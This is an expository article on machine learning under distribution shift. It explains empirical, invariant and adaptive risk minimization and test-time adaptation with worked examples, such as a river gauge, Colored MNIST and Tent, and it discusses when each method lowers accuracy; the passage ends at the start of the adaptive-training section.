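# Invariant risk minimization, adaptive risk minimization and test-time adaptation under distribution shift: what they promise and when they lower accuracy

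## Distribution shift and what each method is allowed to see

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data it receives in use. It can greatly reduce accuracy. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on photographs from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier misidentified 19% of the animals in new photographs from those cameras and 41% of the animals in photographs of the same species from nine other cameras in the region.

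Three families of methods are meant to shrink that gap. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to use features that predict the label equally well in every source of training data. Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) trains a model to adjust itself to a batch of unlabelled inputs. Test-time adaptation (TTA) adjusts an already trained model during use, also from unlabelled inputs. The baseline is standard training, which does nothing special to handle shift but has been hard to beat in large comparisons.

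### Risk, and the guarantee behind standard training

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a guess at its label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores how bad the guess is. If the pairs $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $P$, the risk of $f$ is its expected loss:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples in its place:

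$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* treated this as one of two basic principles of learning. A law of large numbers justifies it. If the examples are independent draws from $P$, the average loss of any fixed $f$ approaches its risk as $n$ grows. If the class of candidate functions is not too rich for the amount of data, the average loss is close to the risk for all of them at once, so a function that does well on the training set also does well on fresh draws from $P$.

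Every step of that argument concerns $P$. Suppose the data in use come from another distribution $Q$. Writing $p$ and $q$ for the two densities, the risk that now matters is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

An example that is rare in training but common in use gets a large weight here, while it barely affects ERM's average. Where $Q$ produces examples that $P$ never does, the ratio's denominator is zero, and the training set holds no information about those examples. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that correcting for the shift is impossible without assumptions about how the two distributions relate. Any method that claims to handle distribution shift therefore relies on some such assumption, whether stated or not.

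### Cows, camels and the kinds of shift

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and it fails on a cow at the beach. Beery and colleagues found the same failure in Clarifai, a commercial recognition service. It labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

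A domain, which some papers call an "environment" or "group", is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a country, hospital, camera or writer. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of the cows stand on grass and one where 90% do. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its link to the label changes between domains. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its link to the label stays the same.

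An invented example shows why ERM relies on the landscape. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Suppose also that the photographs are rather blurry, so the shape indicates the right animal 75% of the time in every country, independently of the landscape. When the two countries are pooled in equal parts, the landscape indicates the right animal 85% of the time. Whenever shape and landscape disagree, the landscape is more likely to be right, so the classifier with the lowest pooled error always follows the landscape and ignores the shape. In a third country, where only 10% of cows stand on grass and 10% of camels on sand, that classifier is right 10% of the time, while one that used the shape alone would still be right 75% of the time.

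The training data did show that the landscape was a less stable cue than the shape. The landscape was right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, while the shape was right 75% of the time in both. Pooling the data from the two countries discards this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that the field does this by habit. The people who built MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, started from data sorted by writer and carefully shuffled it, which made the training and test sets alike but removed the evidence of what stays stable from writer to writer.

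Whether ERM chooses the wrong rule depends partly on the goal. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy case with two candidate rules. The first is wrong on 30% of examples in every domain. The second makes no errors in half the domains and is wrong on 50% of examples in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. That choice suits someone who wants low average error, but the first rule is better for someone responsible for the hospital with the highest error.

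Covariate shift is a kind of distribution shift in which the distribution of inputs changes but $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given inputs, stays the same. For example, pictures from a new camera used at dusk look different, but the correct label for any given picture doesn't change. The classical remedy, which Lipton and colleagues trace to work from 2000, is to weight each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and test input densities, so that pictures typical of the new camera count for more.

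Under label shift, by contrast, the class frequencies change while the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a camera moves from a zoo with as many camels as cows to a farm where one animal in twenty is a camel. A blur that fits both animals equally well has a 50% probability of being a cow at the zoo and a 95% probability at the farm. Because the label probabilities for the same picture have changed, this is not covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues give a medical example in which a model learns to diagnose pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have it, and then an epidemic arrives. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have pneumonia, and a model that still assumes the old rate will tend to miss doubtful cases. Label shift and covariate shift can also occur together. The textbook chapter *Environment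 and Distribution Shift* points out that if the input leaves no doubt about the label, a change in class frequencies leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged too.

Correlation shift is the trouble with the cow on the beach: the relation between some features and the label changes between domains. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give it a formula. They divide the features behind an image into those that determine the label and the rest, and write $p$ and $q$ for the training and test distributions. Among the rest, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the features $z$ that occur in both. The amount of correlation shift is

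$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|\,p(y\mid z) - q(y\mid z)\,\big|\,dz$$

Correlation shift lies between 0 and 1. In the invented example, a picture with grass shows a cow with probability 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.10 in the third country. Each landscape makes up half the pictures in both, so the formula (with a sum in place of the integral) gives 0.75. Features that occur in only one of the two distributions produce what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift. If all the test animals are photographed on snow, which the training set lacks, diversity shift is 1, its maximum, and correlation shift is 0. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

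These categories overlap more than their names suggest. In sharp photographs the shape determines the label, so $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in every country even when the association between landscape and label is reversed. This is technically covariate shift, and it wouldn't lower a perfect classifier's accuracy, but a network that learned to rely on the landscape still fails.

### Three tools

Engineers usually split a deep classifier into two parts, $f = w \circ \varphi$. The feature extractor $\varphi$ turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, some of which respond to horns or humps and some to greenery. The classifier $w$, often the last layer, computes a weighted sum of these numbers to score each label. The division matters because the two parts can fail separately. For example, the extractor may capture the animal's shape well while the classifier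 gives most of its weight to the greenery. IRM aims to learn an extractor whose features make the same classifier the best choice in every training domain.

Batch normalization is a layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a common scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each feature the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

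$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of examples. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace them with fixed values estimated over the training data, so that the output for a picture depends only on that picture. Under distribution shift, these stored values can be badly out of date. Suppose a feature has mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in daylight, but mean 1 and standard deviation 1 at dusk. A value of 2 is above average for a dusk picture, but the stored statistics turn it into −1, well below average. Statistics from a batch of dusk pictures would turn it into +1. Batch-normalization adaptation, the simplest form of TTA, replaces the stored means and variances with those of the test batch. Its drawback, which Ioffe and Szegedy deliberately avoided, is that the label a picture receives depends on which other pictures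 are in the batch.

The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is. If the model gives label $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With two labels, a 50–50 prediction has entropy 0.69 (using natural logarithms), a 90–10 prediction 0.33 and a 99–1 prediction 0.06. Entropy can be computed without the true label, so it is useful when labels are missing. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on artificially corrupted images, and introduced a TTA method that lowers entropy. But entropy measures only confidence, so a wrong prediction can also have low entropy, as when a network calls the cow on the beach a camel with probability 0.99.

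### Who has which data

The approaches differ in the data they may use. The table also includes domain adaptation, an older approach that is easy to confuse with them.

| Approach | Data in training | Data in use | Does the model change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Labelled examples, pooled | One input at a time | No |
| IRM | Labelled examples with domain labels | One input at a time | No |
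| ARM | Labelled examples with domain labels | A batch of unlabelled inputs from one domain | Yes, in a way it practised in training |
| TTA | Whatever produced the source model | The source model and unlabelled test inputs | Yes |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples, plus unlabelled inputs from the target domain | One input at a time | No |

The source model in the TTA row is the trained model before any adaptation. Domain adaptation prepares a model for one particular target whose inputs are available during training. Adapting to a hospital that joins later requires another training run and access to the old data. Wang and colleagues note that the old data are often unavailable for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. ARM and TTA use target inputs only after training. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) argues that a batch of these inputs is often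 available. For example, a handwriting recognizer usually receives a sentence or a paragraph from a new user rather than a single character.

Like TTA, source-free domain adaptation does not use the original training data, but the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) separates the two by timing, since TTA adapts online while the model makes predictions. Test-time training also adapts during use, but it first changes the original training by adding a second task that needs no labels, whereas Tent does not change the original training.

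IRM and ARM both grew out of domain generalization, the problem of learning from several labelled domains to predict in a new one. The problem dates to 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott's *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* classified the blood cells of new patients using samples that experts had labelled for earlier patients. Their predictor took as input both the cell and the patient's whole unlabelled sample, which makes it a direct precursor of ARM. Trained on ten patients, it misclassified 2.29% of the cells of 25 others. Pooling the ten patients' data gave an error of 2.32%, a difference of three cells in ten thousand. Pooled training has been hard to beat ever since, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls its effectiveness a persistent puzzle.

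IRM also builds on work in causal statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that a quantity's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same however the other variables change, as long as nobody interferes with the quantity itself. The method tests subsets of the measured variables, keeps each one that predicts the target in the same way in every environment, and reports the variables that all the kept subsets share. This works for a modest number of measured variables, such as gene activities. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables and that a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything, which is why IRM tries to learn its features.

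### What counts as making things worse

A method degrades performance if it scores below its reference model under equal conditions. For IRM and ARM, which change training, the reference is a model trained with ERM. For TTA, it is the same source model without adaptation, evaluated on the same test inputs.

Most of the difficulty in comparing methods fairly is keeping the conditions equal. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how to do this for methods that change training. Every algorithm started from the same kind of network, used the same data augmentation, and got 20 random draws of its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each test domain. The same rules were used to select the best draw. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new random choices to see how much of any difference was luck, training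 45,900 networks in all. They also insist on separating "oracle" selection, which uses labels from the test domain to choose hyperparameters. A method tuned this way should not be compared with a baseline tuned without those labels.

Even in a careful experiment, ARM has access to a batch of test inputs that plain ERM does not. If ARM is more accurate, the reason may be its special training or simply its access to the batch. To find out which, experimenters can give the ERM model the same batch and a way to use it that takes little compute, such as batch-normalization adaptation. Zhang and colleagues include comparisons of this sort.

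What each method sees is easier to track for TTA. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) used a benchmark of small photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, giving 75 conditions. In each condition, the source model and a fresh copy for every adaptation method received identical batches of 200 images. The paper reports a "harm rate", the share of conditions in which adaptation scores below the source model. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average and batch-normalization adaptation by 12.2. But each method tested scored below the source model in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly under mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast, where the source model was already at least 90% accurate and there was little room for improvement.

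The same method can therefore greatly improve average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering accuracy in particular conditions. Those losses would matter more to someone whose camera mostly takes good pictures. On harder shifts, the loss can be clear from a single comparison. When Wang and colleagues moved a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the source model misclassified 71.3% of them, and Tent raised the error rate to 79.8%.

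## The case for features that predict equally well in every domain

Pooling the domains discards evidence about which correlations will last, and the argument for IRM begins with this loss. Bottou (2019), in *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, described the aim as finding the mechanism that produced the data instead of modelling its surface statistics. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, gives the example of one huge source that repeats the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. A model trained on that source will assign the claim a high probability because it is frequent. A person who also asks teachers, newspapers and encyclopedias finds that every other source disagrees, and drops the claim. IRM tries to check features in a similar way, by testing whether they predict equally well in every domain.

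### The worst domain as the goal

Instead of the average error, IRM is aimed at the error in the worst domain the model could meet:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the risk in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every possible domain, including hypothetical ones. The training domains $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ are a small subset of these.

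No predictor can do well in every possible domain, so Arjovsky and colleagues use causal theory to limit the set of domains. A new domain may change how the inputs arise, however drastically, but the average value of the label, given its direct causes, must stay the same. The noise around that average may vary only within a finite range. Under these rules, they state, the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk uses only the label's direct causes.

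### A river, the rain and a gauge

Their Example 1 has one cause and one effect of the quantity to predict. It helps to give the variables invented names. Let $X_1$ be the rainfall in the hills, $Y$ the level of a river downstream and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge in the river, all measured as deviations from their averages:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

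The second number in each bracket is a variance. The two training domains differ only in $s$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The task is to predict the river's level with a weighted sum $aX_1 + bX_2$.

In a domain with noise variance $s$, least-squares regression on both inputs gives weights of $1/(s+1)$ on the rain and $s/(s+1)$ on the gauge. The gauge gets most of the weight because its error is small. But the weights change with the domain, from 1/11 and 10/11 in the first to 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. The best weight for regression on the gauge alone also changes, from 0.952 to 0.976. Regression on the rain alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both domains.

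If ERM pools the two domains in equal parts, it behaves as if $s$ were 15 and arrives at 1/16 and 15/16. The mean squared error of any rule $(a, b)$ is

$$R^s(a,b) = s\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2$$

so the rules are easy to compare. The last column of the table describes a new domain in which the gauge has jammed at zero.

| Rule | Weights on $X_1$, $X_2$ | Error, $s=10$ | Error, $s=20$ | Error, $s=10$, gauge at zero |
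|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data | 1/16, 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| Lowest error in the worse training domain | 1/21, 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| Copy the gauge | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Invariant rule | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Null rule (always predict zero) | 0, 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

ERM is more than ten times as accurate as the invariant rule while the gauge works, but its error is nearly double the invariant rule's once the gauge jams at zero. If the gauge instead jams at a million, one of the interventions that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, ERM's squared error is about 880 billion and the invariant rule's is still 10. Any nonzero weight on the gauge therefore has an unlimited worst-case error. Because rainfall can also be extreme, so does any weight on the rain other than 1. Only the rule $(1, 0)$ has a finite worst-case error.

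The invariant rule protects against the link between gauge and river breaking, but it can lose a lot of accuracy when the link holds. If the gauge keeps working and only $s$ changes, ERM's rule is more accurate in every domain where $s$ is above about 0.88. The case for IRM therefore depends on expecting links like this one to break.

Several older methods also miss the invariant rule in this example. Robust optimization, which minimizes the largest error over the training domains, raises the weight on the gauge from 15/16 to 20/21 because the noisier domain determines the answer. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a robust solution is always a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so reweighting the domains does not remove the reliance on the gauge. Domain adaptation methods that look for features with the same distribution everywhere would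 reject the rainfall, whose variance is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters and colleagues, would reject the rainfall rule because its errors do not have the same distribution in every domain.

### The definition and the two-level problem

What stays fixed in the example is the best weight on the rain. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a definition. A feature extractor $\varphi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of domains if there is one classifier $w$ that is optimal on top of $\varphi$ in all of them at once:

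$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), and with no restriction on $w$, this means that the expected label given the features is the same in every domain, wherever the domains share feature values. In the cow example, this holds for the shape but not for the landscape.

So does an extractor that outputs nothing at all, if the classes are equally common everywhere, since the best guess without any information is then also the same in each domain. Invariance alone is not enough, and the IRM objective therefore asks for low error as well:

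$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

This is a two-level problem. Checking whether a candidate $\varphi$ is allowed requires solving a separate minimization in every training domain, and each small change to $\varphi$ requires solving them all again. This is impractical with a deep network.

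### From the constraint to a squared gradient

IRMv1, the version used in practice, is derived through a series of simplifications. The first replaces the hard constraint with a penalty, giving the objective $\sum_e R^e(w \circ \varphi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \varphi, e)$, where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is a distance. With squared error and a linear $w$, the best classifier in each domain has a formula,

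$$w^e = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(X^e)\varphi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(X^e)\,Y^e\right]$$

so one could penalize $\lVert w - w^e \rVert^2$. Example 1 shows why this goes badly. Let $\varphi$ pass on the rainfall unchanged and the gauge reading multiplied by $c$, and set $w = (1, 0)$. The extractor we want has $c = 0$, and there the distance is zero. But for any other $c$, however small, the best classifier simply undoes the shrinking: it gives the second feature a weight of $s/(c(s+1))$, which explodes as $c$ approaches zero. For $s = 10$ the penalty is about 0.83 at $c = 10$, 1.7 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and over 8,000 at $c = 0.01$. Gradient descent would run away from the right answer, which is an isolated point at the top of a cliff.

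The culprit is the matrix inverse, and multiplying it out removes the problem:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}(w,\varphi,e) = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(X^e)\varphi(X^e)^\top\right] w - \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(X^e)\,Y^e\right] \right\rVert^2$$

This is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in domain $e$. In the example it equals $c^2 s^2$, which is smooth in $c$ and has its minimum at $c = 0$.

Training can still drive the penalty toward zero without any gain in invariance. If it multiplies all the features by 0.01 and all the classifier's weights by 100, the predictions stay the same but $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ drops by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\varphi$. In principle, this doesn't restrict which predictors the model can learn, because an invertible change to the features can turn any nonzero linear classifier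 into any other.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" then fixes the classifier $w$ at 1.0, which makes the feature extractor $\varphi$ the entire predictor. A theorem supports this for linear models. A weight vector $v$ is the product of some linear extractor and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every domain, where $R^e$ is the error in domain $e$. So it is enough to check whether scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in any domain.

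The last step is to notice that for squared error, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, up to a constant. A gradient exists for other losses too, so the same expression works for cross-entropy and for deep networks. Writing $f$ for the whole predictor, the IRMv1 objective is

$$\min_{f} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot f) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

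With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM with equal weight on each domain. To estimate the penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same domain, because the square of a single noisy gradient estimate is too large on average.

The dummy multiplier tests whether scaling all of a rule's predictions up or down would reduce its error in a domain. ERM's rule for the river would have slightly lower error if its predictions were all 1.5% smaller in the domain with $s = 10$ and 0.8% larger in the domain with $s = 20$. These tiny, opposite miscalibrations are the only signal IRMv1 can use.

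### What the penalty leaves standing

For a rule $(a, b)$ in Example 1, the gradient is zero in the domain with noise variance $s$ when

$$s\left[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\right] = b^2$$

In a single domain, the rules that satisfy this equation form an ellipse, which includes the ordinary regression on both inputs. But the equation has to hold for both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The bracket and the right-hand side don't depend on $s$, so both must be zero. That makes $b = 0$ and reduces the bracket to $a(1-a)$, so $a$ is either 1 or 0. Only the invariant rule $(1, 0)$ and the null rule $(0, 0)$ satisfy the equation in both domains. The null rule has twice the error of the invariant rule in each domain, so the error term in the objective rules it out.

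Two domains that differ only in noise level are enough for the algorithm to distinguish the cause from the effect, without prior information about which is which. This is the most attractive result in the IRM paper.

It holds exactly only when $\lambda$ is infinite. The two ellipses touch at $(1, 0)$ without crossing, so a rule can put a little weight on the gauge with almost no penalty. At $\lambda = 100$, the objective is lowest near $(0.74, 0.46)$, where nearly half the gauge's weight remains. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the gauge's weight falls to about 0.055. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a version of this example uses the same ratio, multiplying the error term by 0.00001 and leaving the penalty at full size.

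The invariant rule's total error over the two training domains is 30, compared with 1.9 for ERM's rule. The gap would be the same on fresh data from those domains, so anyone who judges a model by such data will conclude that IRM has made it worse.

### The linear guarantee

Example 1 has two inputs, and the cause is one of them. In a photograph the causes are mixed into thousands of pixels. The paper's main theorem covers a linear version of that situation. It assumes that

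- the label is a linear function of some hidden variables $Z_1$ plus noise with mean zero, and the noise is independent of $Z_1$;
- the observed input $X$, with $d$ coordinates, is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other hidden variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way at all;
- some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$;
- the training domains differ enough from one another, a condition called linear general position.

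Suppose that training finds a linear extractor of rank $r$ (one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs) with a common optimal classifier in all the training domains. If there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

such domains, the same classifier is optimal in every domain in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, including those nobody has seen. Compared with the guarantee for invariant causal prediction, this one needs no Gaussian data, no causal graph over the observed variables and no particular kind of intervention.

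The diversity condition is mild in that domains chosen at random satisfy it almost surely, but the domains must have different distributions. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so the method gains nothing from the split. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable one. Lopez-Paz still considers the lack of a recipe for choosing domains a central obstacle.

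The condition on the number of domains is harder to meet. With 100 inputs and an extractor of rank 10, the theorem requires 101 domains. At rank 50 it requires 53, because an extractor that discards less can fail in fewer ways. Few datasets include that many hospitals or cameras, and a photograph has far more than 100 pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, with some justification, because it requires four domains for Example 1, where two were enough.

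In the simulations in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, IRM also did well with only three training domains. The simulations extended Example 1 to ten causes and ten effects, in some cases with hidden common causes or with the inputs scrambled together. IRM recovered the most accurate weights in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

Arjovsky and colleagues had no guarantee for nonlinear models, including deep networks. They hoped that each new domain would remove one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, as in the linear case, but could not find conditions under which they could prove this. They also left open whether some predictors that are not invariant might score well on both terms of the objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) confirmed this gap, showing that training with the practical penalty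 can miss the intended invariance and generalize worse than ERM.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replace the fixed linear classifier with the average of several classifiers, one for each domain. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own domain. When no such adjustment helps any more, the average must be optimal in every domain, because changing any one classifier could have moved the average anywhere. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages that meet this condition are exactly the invariant predictors, for many nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. The proof covers only the training domains, so a nonlinear predictor may not stay invariant in a new one.

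### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which colour, the spurious feature, predicts the label better than shape does during training. They labelled the MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. Then they flipped each label with probability 25%, so that no rule based on shape can be right more than 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green according to its (possibly flipped) label, but reversed the colour in 20% of images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

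The design needs label noise because shape would otherwise predict the label perfectly, and a network could reach zero training error without using colour. The noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in the pooled training data, just as landscape was the better predictor in the invented cow and camel example, which uses the same percentages.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
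|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (oracle) | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

These are averages over ten runs. ERM is far less accurate than a coin toss in the test domain, as expected if it relies mostly on colour. Compared with ERM, IRM is 16.6 points less accurate in training and almost 50 points more accurate on the test. It comes within about six points of the oracle, a network given no colour information, although it was trained on just two domains and nothing in its training identified colour as the problem.

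The result is striking but narrow. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that some forms of domain adaptation could in principle solve this task equally well, because the mix of digits is the same in every domain. The trained model was also not perfectly invariant, particularly for its most confident predictions, which they attribute to small samples. The 66.9% is also hard to reach. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, got above 60% on the test domain after a long search through hyperparameters, and its results varied considerably with the random seed. Its most common failure was the null rule again, in which too heavy a penalty made the network give the same output for every image and stay at 50% accuracy for the rest of training.

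IRM has mostly failed to beat ERM on ordinary datasets, and its inventors do not claim otherwise. In a 2022 note, Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem" but that it was "too early to give up". Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited" and offers two reasons. First, a class label carries only a few bits of information, too few to show which mechanism a model has learned. Second, the two-level problem is so hard that everyone uses approximations like IRMv1. On this view, the principle is sound but the tools are poor. The claim about the tools is easier to accept, because IRM has rarely beaten ERM on real data and so the principle has not been tested much.

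### When standard training is enough

The IRM paper ends with an unusually candid discussion of ERM, the rival method, written as a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. They try to work out when ERM performs poorly, but they also find much in its favour.

Whether invariance helps depends largely on where the labels come from. In most image datasets, a person looked at the picture and wrote down what it showed. The picture caused the label, and annotators everywhere label in much the same, nearly deterministic way. The relation between input and label is then stable across domains, and Irma concludes that ERM has a great chance of succeeding. She expects invariance to help in cases such as an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, because the tumour caused both and the relation between them may well change from hospital to hospital.

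The case for ERM is also strong when some function in the model's class makes no errors in any domain, which the paper calls the realizable case. That function is invariant and also minimizes the training error, so it satisfies both principles. ERM may still need data from a great many domains to find it, since a function with zero training error can still make errors on inputs unlike any seen before. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) extends the point to all pure covariate shift. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in every domain, the raw input already passes the invariance test, and there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM.

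When a network has more parameters than training examples, many rules fit the data perfectly, and training tends to settle on a simple one. Spurious features are often the simple ones (a large patch of green is easier to detect than a cow), so Eric and Irma see a possible use for IRM here. A model that is too small may be unable to represent a useful invariant rule. If $Y = X^2$ and the model is linear, for example, the only invariant rule it can represent is to predict zero, even though $X$ is the sole cause of $Y$. In such cases, Eric advises turning the penalty down and going back to ERM.

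The cow on the beach fits this account poorly, and the biopsy example supports IRM better. People labelled the cow photographs, and in a clear picture the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. By the paper's own reasoning, the problem is then too little data from unusual places, so invariance might help a network choose the right rule, but ERM trained on enough photographs of cows on different beaches would do as well.

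### Penalizing unequal risks

The best-known relative of IRMv1 is V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, from the same paper by Krueger and colleagues. It drops the condition on the classifier and penalizes differences between the risks in the $m$ training domains:

$$\min_f \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right)$$

A model that relies on colour has a higher risk in the domain where colour is less reliable, so a large $\beta$ pushes it towards shape. V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test domain with IRM's hyperparameters, and it beat IRM on three variants that added covariate shift. But equal risks are the wrong target when some domains are noisier than others. In the river example, the invariant rule has an error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, and the only linear rule with equal errors copies the gauge, which is the feature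 the method should discard. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx did poorly on simulated tasks with this kind of noise, while IRM succeeded. On four standard benchmarks, V-REx scored within a point of ERM, sometimes above and sometimes below. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) object in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx had little theory behind it, and they propose a slightly different regularizer to supply some. Both penalties remain in use. *RMBRec* (2026) applies them to recommender systems and finds risk extrapolation more stable than IRMv1.

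## The case for training a model to adapt

IRM and V-REx both look for a single rule that works in every domain, but sometimes no such rule exists. Zhang and colleagues show a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or a double-storey "a", as in printed type. Which one it is depends on the writer, and nothing in the image separates the two readings. A model that sees only this character must give every writer the same answer, so it will be wrong for some of them even if it was trained for invariance.

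The writer's other characters can help identify an ambiguous one. The writer in the example draws double-storey a's and 2s without loops, so the ambiguous character is an "a". A model trained with ERM labels it "2". Zhang and colleagues show that a model trained with ARM also labels it "2" when given only two unlabelled characters from this writer, but labels it "a" when given a batch of 50.

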